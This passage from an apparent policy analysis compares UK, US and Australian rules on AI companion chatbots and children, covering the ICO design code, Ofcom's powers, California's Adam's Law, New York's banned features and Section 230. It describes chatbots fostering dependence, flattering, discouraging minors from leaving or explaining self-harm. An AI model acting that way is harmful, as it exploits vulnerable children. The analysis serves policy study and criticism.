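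A chatbot could also collect almost no data, delete each conversation after an hour, and still explain a method of self-harm to a child who asked. Its operator may have met every standard on defaults, minimization and profiling. The ICO could argue that generating any reply involves processing the child's message, and that a dangerous reply makes the processing unfair. But the data protection regulator would then have to judge almost everything a chatbot writes, and the argument is untested in the UK courts. Even Italy's regulator, which fined Replika's developer under closely related law, relied on failures over data use, privacy notices and age checks.

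The impact assessment has the widest reach because the Code directs companies to consider emotional harm, compulsive use and exposure to harmful content. The assessment requires a company to think about dangerous replies before launch, but it doesn't list replies the chatbot must never give.

### The investigation of Snap's My AI

The ICO has already investigated whether a company met its duty to assess the risks of a chatbot. In April 2023 Snap made My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology, available to all Snapchat users in the UK. The ICO began investigating that June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October. Its provisional view was that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks to users' privacy before launch, particularly for children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.

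Snap carried out a more thorough review and showed the ICO what it had done to reduce the risks. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law. It issued no final enforcement notice or fine.

The ICO got a result in less than a year without proving that My AI had injured anyone, which compares well with a lawsuit. But teenagers could use the chatbot throughout the investigation, and the outcome set no public limit on what it could say to them.

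### Compliance and the changes companies made

Several large services changed their designs shortly before the Code took full effect in 2021. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers, TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening, and Instagram made new teenagers' accounts private by default. Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The most in any year was 42, in 2021.

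The timing suggests that the Code had an effect, but it can't account for all of these changes, because the companies were also under pressure from American politicians and preparing for new European rules. The Code has also had influence abroad, most obviously on a California statute that has spent years in litigation.

Fines have been less common. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023, partly for letting children under 13 use the service without parental consent, though this happened before the Code took full effect. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million for weak age checks and for failing to assess risks to children. Both cases are relevant to companion apps because many of them have relied on users to state their own age.

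*The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, by the children's rights charity 5Rights, reports that the ICO did not confirm any service as fully compliant in its 2024–25 progress update. 5Rights concludes that no service has achieved full compliance. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the ICO may not have checked some services against all 15 standards. Either way, parents have no list of compliant services to consult.

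### The case for enforcing the existing Code

5Rights argues that the Code can already protect children from AI if the ICO enforces every standard. Companies would have to collect less data, stop profiling and manipulating children, set protective defaults and build systems that children can understand. The charity objects to "piecemeal enforcement," in which a company improves its privacy settings and leaves the rest of the service alone.

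The charity's founder, Beeban Kidron, led the campaign in Parliament to create the Code, so the charity is not a neutral judge of it. Its argument still has merit, because the Code already applies to services that newer laws miss, and inspectors can examine a company's internal decisions before any child is hurt. Enforcing the Code would also be quicker than negotiating a new definition of a companion chatbot.

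5Rights has written its own *Children & AI Design Code* to show developers how to do this. Developers who follow it identify and reduce risks to children at every stage of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement. These risks include manipulation, emotional dependence and misuse of data. The code would be a useful basis for an impact assessment, especially for a small company that has never considered how a 14-year-old might use its product.

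But the charity's code is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty for that alone. Even strict ICO enforcement of good data practices can't make up for the lack of a rule about content. Protecting a child's privacy can also conflict with protecting their safety, because a service that deletes conversations quickly may lose the pattern of messages that would have revealed a crisis. Better enforcement of the Code is worthwhile, but the newer laws would still have been needed.

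### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with content directly, but Parliament designed it mainly for search engines and services where people share material with each other. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it belongs to a service where users share content, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it publishes pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple sources, and it can't generate pornography.

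So the Act probably covers an app where users publish their chats for others to read. It probably also covers a general assistant that searches the web, although *The Era of Answer Engines*, an Ofcom discussion paper, takes no view on whether any particular AI search tool counts as a search service. An app that offers only one private AI companion, with no web search and a reliable block on pornography, is outside the Act even if it pressures a child every night to keep chatting.

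The government says that most of the chatbots children use most often are already covered. But private companion apps are among the most likely to be left out, and companion apps did much worse than general assistants in the American test with simulated adolescents in crisis. The duties on chatbots that are covered mainly concern illegal content and specified kinds of content harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder. These duties are poorly suited to friendly conversations that gradually make a child dependent.

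Ofcom has used the Act against a companion service, but over pornography. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, whose character chatbots had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025. Ofcom was investigating whether Novi had the age checks that the Act requires for pornographic material. If Novi removed that material, this part of the Act would no longer apply, even if its characters remained just as possessive.

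### The powers that Parliament added in 2026

In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). After a scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked the powers to act against the image tool.

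At the end of April 2026, Parliament passed two Acts that amend the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains the changes each one makes.

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend online safety duties to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, in order to reduce harm from illegal AI content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offenses. This could bring in the private chatbots that the Online Safety Act missed. But the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the power is limited to illegal conduct. It would not cover legal behavior, such as a chatbot expressing hurt when a teenager logs off.

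The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act is more useful for limiting companion chatbots. Ministers can require specified services to keep out children below a chosen age, or to restrict some features for them, for example through time limits and curfews. They can also change the age of digital consent, and set a different age for chatbots than for other services.

Under this second power, a minister could ban romantic characters for everyone under 18. It is less clear whether a minister could cap how often a chatbot answers a goodbye with a manipulative message, because the power covers children's access to a service or feature rather than how the feature behaves. A drafter might have to define "messages that discourage leaving" as a feature, and the courts might not accept that definition.

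Neither Act limits companion chatbots until ministers make regulations, which are detailed rules issued under an Act. Both Houses of Parliament must approve regulations made under the second power.

### The June 2026 announcement

On June 15, 2026 the government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, applies the ban more narrowly, to services "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships to their users." Children could still use general chatbots, but users would have to prove that they were over 18 before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

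An AI boyfriend that calls the 14-year-old its soulmate and acts resentful of her friends, but never mentions sex, is romantic and possibly harmful, yet it might not be covered by a ban on services that primarily offer sexual relationships. Kendall had described the ban as applying to sexual or romantic role-play, so the final regulations could still be broader than the progress statement.

The government had public support for going further. In the consultation behind the announcement, 95% of responses to the parents' survey favored limits on what chatbots can do, as did 74% of young people. Respondents were self-selected, so these percentages may not match national opinion. DSIT also acknowledged the evidence on emotionally manipulative features, but at that stage promised only to keep examining them.

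In July, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's fuller response, added mandatory breaks for all chatbot users under 18. An expert panel will advise on how frequent and how long the breaks should be. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt. The government also promised action on harmful mental health advice and said it might ban children from some services if other measures failed.

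An inspector can easily check for a break, and a break would interrupt an evening of role-play, but it wouldn't change how the character behaves. Unless the regulations also cover the messages around a break, the chatbot could end one session with a cliffhanger and start the next by telling the user how much it had missed her.

### What had become law by December 2026

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, resigned a week after the June announcement, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) warned that the plan might be delayed. The new government under Andy Burnham kept the plan, at least formally. The *Fact sheet* (2026) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), updated in September, still included the chatbot measures and mandatory breaks.

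The first regulations deal with social media. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the government announced on December 7, 2026 that, from May 26, 2027, platforms would have to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The rules apply to services that let users view other people's content and have an infinite feed or certain other features designed to hold attention, so they don't cover a private companion chatbot.

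| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No social media accounts for under-16s | Regulations going to Parliament, with effect from May 26, 2027 |
| No chatbots mainly for sexual relationships for under-18s | Announced in June, not in the first regulations |
| Proof of age for sexually explicit features on general chatbots | Announced in June, not in the first regulations |
| Mandatory chatbot breaks for under-18s | Announced in July, frequency and length undecided |
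| Action on harmful mental health advice | Announced in July, measures undecided |

The UK has announced a ban on romantic companions for minors but has not yet enacted one. The government has said it will present more regulations by May 2027. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) lists their planned subjects as contact with strangers, live-streaming, overnight curfews, autoplay and access to feeds without an account. Chatbots are not on that list, although the government's earlier commitment to regulate them still stands.

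New rules will also need a regulator that enforces them. By June 2026 Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations under the Online Safety Act and issued just over £4 million in fines, according to DSIT. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes about internet law, records complaints that Ofcom is too cautious and that the Act makes services remove too much. Smith argues that a system requiring Ofcom to consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. Ofcom is due to get another £20 million next year, which should help with staffing but won't remove the duty to consult.

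### Criticism that the ban misses general companion apps

CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports the objection that a ban aimed at sexual or romantic services would miss general companion apps. These apps can also foster dependency, and users can create intimate characters on a service that advertises itself as entertainment. The criticism is persuasive because a "primary purpose" test depends heavily on how a company presents its product. A developer could add homework help or adventure stories without changing the character a teenager talks to.

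A ban could also push teenagers toward worse products. CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, smaller developers set up services to attract them and advertised on social media. Such apps are cheap to build and generally less safe. Enforcement therefore has to reach small developers as well as famous ones, but this risk isn't a reason to let children keep access to sexual chatbots.

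The government already has a model for a broader rule. The Department for Education's safety standards for AI products in schools tell developers not to imply that a chatbot has emotions or to cultivate personal relationships with pupils. They also advise against flattery, designs that prolong use, and isolating phrases such as "No one else will understand." Pupils are therefore better protected from chatbots that encourage emotional attachment when they are at school than when they are at home.

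Applying those standards to every chatbot would go too far, because a ban on all signs of personality would rule out harmless stories and games. But the warnings about isolation and prolonged use could apply to companion apps almost unchanged. Drafters will also have to define the "intimate functionalities" that Kendall wants general chatbots to restrict. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* suggests starting from a standard on simulated empathy that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. The article's author chaired the group that created the standard, so has an interest in its adoption, and it is only a recommended practice. Ministers could still save time by borrowing its definitions. Eight in ten UK children already use AI chatbots, some for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

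## Chatbot statutes in the United States and Australia

California and New York passed detailed limits on what chatbots may do with minors while British ministers were still deciding how to use their new powers. California's newest law mainly requires companies to assess risks, set protective defaults and take reasonable measures against a list of behaviors. New York's law bans a list of features outright. The same message can be treated differently under the two laws, and differently again under Australia's online safety code.

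### California's first law and the vetoed bill

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Olshan's summary, *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), the law covers AI systems that have a natural-language interface and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

Under SB 243, a company must tell users that its chatbot isn't human whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users in danger to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can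 sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

These rules cost little to follow and are easy to check. But a company could follow all of them and still offer a 14-year-old girl a chatbot that plays a jealous boyfriend and begs her to stay. The duties toward minors also depend on what the company knows about a user's age, so a company could avoid most of them by never asking.

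Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, or validating the child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. He said such broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. The objection was reasonable, because a developer can make harmful replies rare but can't honestly promise that the model is incapable of them.

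### Adam's Law

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1064, returned in 2026 with SB 1119, a bill she wrote with Buffy Wicks and Steve Padilla. They called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI backed the bill. It passed with overwhelming bipartisan support, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* calls it SB 3001, but that is the number of a Hawaii law.

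Adam's Law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children, according to the final text in CalMatters' database of California bills. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, flattering the child more than the context warrants, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. A single such reply doesn't break the law if the company's precautions were reasonable.

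The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Its other main duties start at different times.

| Duty | What the company must do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Evaluate harms to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reduce the risks it finds | July 1, 2027 |
| Default settings | Turn off long-term memory and push notifications, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day | July 1, 2027 |
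| Crisis protocol | Refer a child in danger to a crisis service and, if the threat is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline | July 1, 2027 |
| Data | Stop selling children's chat data or using it to target advertising | July 1, 2027 |
| Independent audit | Have an outside auditor check compliance every two years | January 1, 2029, or January 1, 2032 for companies with revenue under $500 million |

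Only a parent can change the default settings, which stay in place if no parent links an account. The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to stored conversations as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, notices and listed behaviors. The child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. A parent therefore can't sue just because a company skipped its risk assessment.

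Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Earlier versions also allowed punitive damages and required auditors to send their full reports to the attorney general. Under the final text, the company sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one, and the attorney general can demand the full report only "for cause." The public will learn little from these audits unless the summaries include failure rates.

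Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in some protections for minors. It repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors without delaying the repeal. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, six months before most of the new duties begin. During the gap, state law would not require break reminders for children. The repeal also removes the $1,000 minimum that a child could claim when a company broke the old duties. The notice and suicide protocol that SB 243 requires for all users would remain.

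### New York's twelve banned features

New York's first companion chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025, resembles SB 243. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a far stricter law for minors, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

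The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses." That plainly includes ChatGPT, which the 2025 law may not cover. A company may not give a minor a chatbot with design features that do any of the following:

1. Suggest that the chatbot is a human or living character, or that it has human emotions.
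2. State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority.
3. Present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals.
4. Flatter the user.
5. Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.
6. Use health or other personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.
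7. Deceive minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings.
8. Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies in regulations.
9. Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol.
10. Encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid professional or adult help.
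11. Put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.
12. Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. But a company can't avoid the law by not checking ages, because it may offer these features only after using an acceptable method to determine that the user isn't a minor. It can take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be under 18. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information afterward. A company that uses an acceptable method and still mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult has probably not broken the law.

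Only the attorney general can enforce the bans. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as orders to change the chatbot, pay damages, or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An earlier version would also have let individuals sue, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Families in New York will have to rely on the attorney general or bring an ordinary injury suit.

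### "I missed you" under the two laws

Suppose a company knows that a lonely user of its chatbot app is 15. She opens the app on Monday after a weekend away and types, "Nobody sat with me at lunch." The chatbot replies, "I missed you."

The reply could violate New York's law on three grounds. It suggests that the chatbot has a human emotion, it implies a personal relationship with her, and the attorney general could call it an emotional appeal. Any one of these would be enough, and the state wouldn't have to prove that the message hurt her. The company's best defense would be that the law bans design features and a stray reply isn't one. That defense would fail if the chatbot routinely greeted minors this way. If it did so 10,000 times and a court counted each message as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, although a judge could set a much lower figure.

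In California, a prosecutor could argue that "I missed you" amounts to a claim to be capable of emotion, but would also have to show that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent such claims. A standing instruction to act affectionate toward returning users would be strong evidence that it had not. If the company had trained the chatbot not to claim feelings, and its tests had found one such reply in 10,000, the company would probably win.

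California's defaults would also make the exchange less likely. With memory off, the chatbot would have no earlier conversations to draw on, and with notifications off, it couldn't send the same message on Saturday. The girl could sue only if she suffered serious emotional distress, and a single "I missed you" would hardly cause that.

Other replies to the same girl would also get different treatment.

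| Reply | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "I missed you." | Unlawful if a design feature produces it | Lawful if the company took reasonable measures to prevent it |
| "I think you deserve better friends." | Probably unlawful, as a personal opinion | Probably lawful |
| "You told me on Friday about your panic attack. How are you now?" | Unlawful, because it uses health information from an earlier session | Unavailable by default, but a parent can turn memory on |
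| "That sounds lonely. Is there an adult at school you could talk to?" | Probably lawful | Lawful |

New York's rule is easier to check, because an investigator needs little more than a test account, while a California prosecutor needs to know how the company trained and tested its chatbot. But if the girl had described a suicide plan on Friday, a literal reading of New York's ban on using earlier disclosures would stop the chatbot from taking it into account on Monday. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory, and New York should have done the same.

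### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from New York's main business association, argues that an earlier draft of the bill had overly broad definitions and would in effect ban minors from educational, research and general-purpose tools they use every day. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), another superseded version, exempted customer service chatbots and internal business systems but not research or technical tools. The final text also exempts research and technical tools, but only if the chatbot can't respond on any other topic.

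That exemption will help a narrow coding tool but not a general assistant that students use for homework. If a student asks ChatGPT to play Abraham Lincoln for a history project, the chatbot would be presenting itself as a real human being, which New York bans. If she asks which of two essay openings is better, the chatbot can probably call the second one clearer but should avoid writing "I prefer the second." A company could adapt to these rules without excluding minors, but a cautious one might exclude them anyway because the penalties are large. So the objection has some merit, although calling the law a ban is an exaggeration.

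Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum raises the related problem of vagueness, questioning in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." New York doesn't define flattery, for example, so a chatbot that opens with "Great question!" may or may not be breaking the law. California's test of praise "disproportionate to the context" gives a company slightly more guidance.

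The New York bill's sponsors have mostly replied by defending its purpose. Kristen Gonzalez, its Senate sponsor, told LaCasse that it puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" after companies had profited from underage users. The New York State Senate says she developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, using current research on AI companions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defends the bill as a limit on features that simulate companionship. Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends.

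These are good reasons to limit simulated companionship, but they don't settle how the law applies to a phrase like "Great question!" The attorney general can clarify this by issuing regulations. The law applies even without them, however, and companies had only about two months between its signing and its start date.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the compliance duties in California's bill too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to the bill's overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network, another industry group, argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. By contrast, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said that AB 2023, a twin of SB 1119, did not go far enough, according to a second Assembly analysis.

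The final text partly meets TechNet's objection by repealing SB 243's separate duties for minors. It also exempts smaller companies from the audits until 2032, although they must still assess risks and check ages. Small developers run many of the dedicated companion apps, so some of the riskiest chatbots may go without an outside audit for years.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that didn't work for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. California's law includes versions of all three, but it also requires companies to check users' ages unless they treat every user as a child.

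### Australia's code

Australia regulates chatbots mainly by what they can generate. Industry bodies draft online safety codes, which companies must follow once the eSafety Commissioner registers them. Most chatbots are covered by the code for "designated internet services", a legal category that also includes pornography sites and file storage services. That code has been in force since March 2026.

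According to Fraser and colleagues, a company first assesses the risk that its chatbot will generate restricted material, such as sexually explicit content, self-harm material or instructions for violence. Suitably qualified staff must write the assessment and consider how many users are children. If the risk is high, the company must check ages and control access. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards that reduce harmful output. If it chooses safeguards, it must test and update them.

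The company must also employ safety staff, handle complaints and report to the commissioner every year. These duties regularly show the regulator what companies are doing, whereas SB 243 relies largely on private lawsuits and published protocols.

The code also applies further up the supply chain than the American laws do. Platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must require their customers to follow the code and Australian law, and must take complaints from users. This could help against developers who download a free model and turn it into a companion app with no safeguards, but it won't do much about teenagers who already have a copy of the model at home.

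In Australia, a chatbot could lawfully tell a 15-year-old "I missed you" every day, because the message isn't sexual and doesn't encourage self-harm or violence. The code has few explicit rules about the relationship between user and chatbot, though Fraser and colleagues point out that the commissioner could use future guidance to make companies consider unhealthy attachment in their risk assessments.

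### The case for a general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code with SB 243, New York's 2025 law and OpenAI's own policies. They argue that good regulation needs access controls and content limits, rules about the relationship between user and chatbot, and ways to hold companies accountable. None of the four approaches fully combined these. They rated Australia's as the most balanced because industry expertise shapes the rules and a regulator can enforce them. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner.

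Their deeper criticism is of risk-based regulation in general, which identifies particular harms and requires companies to manage them. Many of the harms they worry about build up over months of conversation, even if no single message is dangerous. A company can also complete every required assessment and still profit from users' dependence. They therefore propose an open-ended duty of care that would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in their users' best interests. Complying with specific rules would not be enough.

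The newer laws address part of this criticism. Adam's Law comes close to the mixture the researchers wanted by combining age checks, limits on emotional manipulation and independent audits, but only for minors. Adults get little more than a notice that the chatbot isn't human, even if it tells them "I missed you".

A general duty could cover that user and tactics nobody has thought to list. But it would be harder for a company to follow, since an engineer can't tell from "best interests" whether to allow "I missed you." Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that companies would press for precise rules, as happened in the UK, where a planned broad duty became a set of fairly specific requirements. The California bill also became more specific when legislators deleted its general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. A duty of care would probably work best alongside a list of specific bans, with the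 bans settling the easy cases and the duty covering the rest.

### How many states have acted

The number of US states with chatbot safety laws depends on how such laws are defined. LaCasse puts the total at 12 as of July 2026, while JCOTS found 16 by the end of that month. The newest laws in California and New York don't add to either number, because both states had already passed chatbot safety laws in 2025.

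Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children well. The laws do differ, as the "I missed you" example shows, but a company can usually comply in both California and New York by giving minors the stricter version of each feature. Several rules, such as those against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, are largely the same. The main problem would be laws that conflict, for example if one state required a chatbot to remember a suicidal disclosure and another prohibited it.

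### The bills in Congress

A federal statute could give every state the same rules, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

| Bill | Approach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors and require age verification | Introduced in the Senate in October 2025, not law |
| CHATBOT Act | Give parents control over children's chatbot accounts | Similar rules cleared a Senate committee in August 2026, not law |
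| KIDS Act | Combine many children's online safety measures in one package | Passed by the House in June 2026, not law |

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package on August 5. In *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, Birnbaum (2026) reports that it would require AI companies to protect children's privacy and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access to chatbots. The accounts appear to come from the CHATBOT Act, which Mullin (2026) opposes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The objection in the title is strongest for older teenagers, who may need to ask about something they can't safely raise with a parent.

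The two chambers disagree mainly about liability. The Senate package includes the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The House version has no such duty, and several senators called it "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) had already described the competing Senate measure as an obstacle. The committee's vote sent the bill to the Senate floor, but lawmakers still had to settle their differences with the House (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Like the AI LEAD Act, these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January.

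### Attempts to override state laws

Federal officials have also tried to stop states from regulating AI, an effort known as preemption because federal law would displace state law on the same subject. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

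In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these federal measures is a statute. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs either Congress or a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court ruled on the challenges to the original.

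ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The strictest chatbot laws came months later.

The leading preemption bill in the House probably wouldn't override those laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. A July summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) ties that restriction to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

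Adam's Law also requires audits, so the bill's exceptions matter. They preserve state protections for minors, generally applicable law, and rules for businesses that deploy AI. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad override of state chatbot laws less likely, but companies can still challenge those laws under the First Amendment.

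## Section 230 and the First Amendment as limits on US rules and lawsuits

A chatbot company facing a lawsuit or a new state law in the United States can raise two federal defenses. Section 230 bars claims that would hold an online service liable for other people's content. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it applies to private lawsuits as well as statutes because a court that orders a company to pay damages for its speech is using government power. The two defenses are hard to combine, because a company that claims a chatbot's replies as its own speech can hardly argue that somebody else supplied them.

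### How Section 230 works

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helped create a sentence can therefore be one of its providers and lose protection, even if a user wrote most of it.

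A literal reading of "in part" might cover a website that only gave users a box to type in. Courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied this test in 2008 to Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped develop any unlawful discrimination in those answers, but that it remained protected for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box.

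Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Three young men had died in a crash after their car reached 123 miles an hour, and the parents alleged that Snap knew users expected a reward for passing 100. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product and did not depend on what any user's message said.

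The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it. Another user had made the video, but the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in 2025, treating recommendations as part of publishing.

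Massachusetts' highest court allowed a design claim against Instagram in April 2026. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court reasoned the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from the content it published. The state had alleged that Instagram's features "exploit" young users' vulnerability to addiction, according to Mondaq's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

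### Applying Section 230 to chatbots

Suppose a teenager says goodnight and a companion chatbot replies, "I'll be so lonely without you." No other user wrote that sentence, and the company trained or chose the model and wrote its instructions, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating the reply. The company could argue that the model is a neutral tool that rearranges other people's writing in response to a prompt. That argument is weak here because the teenager didn't ask for anything like that reply. It would be stronger if a user pasted in a libel about a neighbor and asked the chatbot to fix the spelling.

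Section 230 is harder to apply when another user wrote the character. On Character.AI, users can create a character by supplying a name, a greeting and a description, and strangers can then talk to it. If the greeting itself is harmful, Section 230 probably protects the company, since the user wrote every word. If the description says only "jealous vampire boyfriend" and the model generates a message telling a child to drop her friends, the company has contributed much more. The difficult case is a description that instructs the character to isolate people from their friends. Because the model wrote the message from a user's harmful idea, a court would have to decide how much the company contributed to what made the message harmful.

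Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's summary of web pages probably depends on how closely the summary follows them. In 2016, a federal appeals court protected Google over a search excerpt that cut a web page's text in a misleading place. A summary that accurately repeats a source's false statement is somewhat like that excerpt. But if the model adds an accusation that appears in none of the sources, the company can't easily blame them for it. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law when Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt's *liability* coverage, the court found that the overview was Google's own content, partly because the linked sources didn't make the connection. The ruling isn't precedent for Section 230, but an American judge might find the comparison useful.

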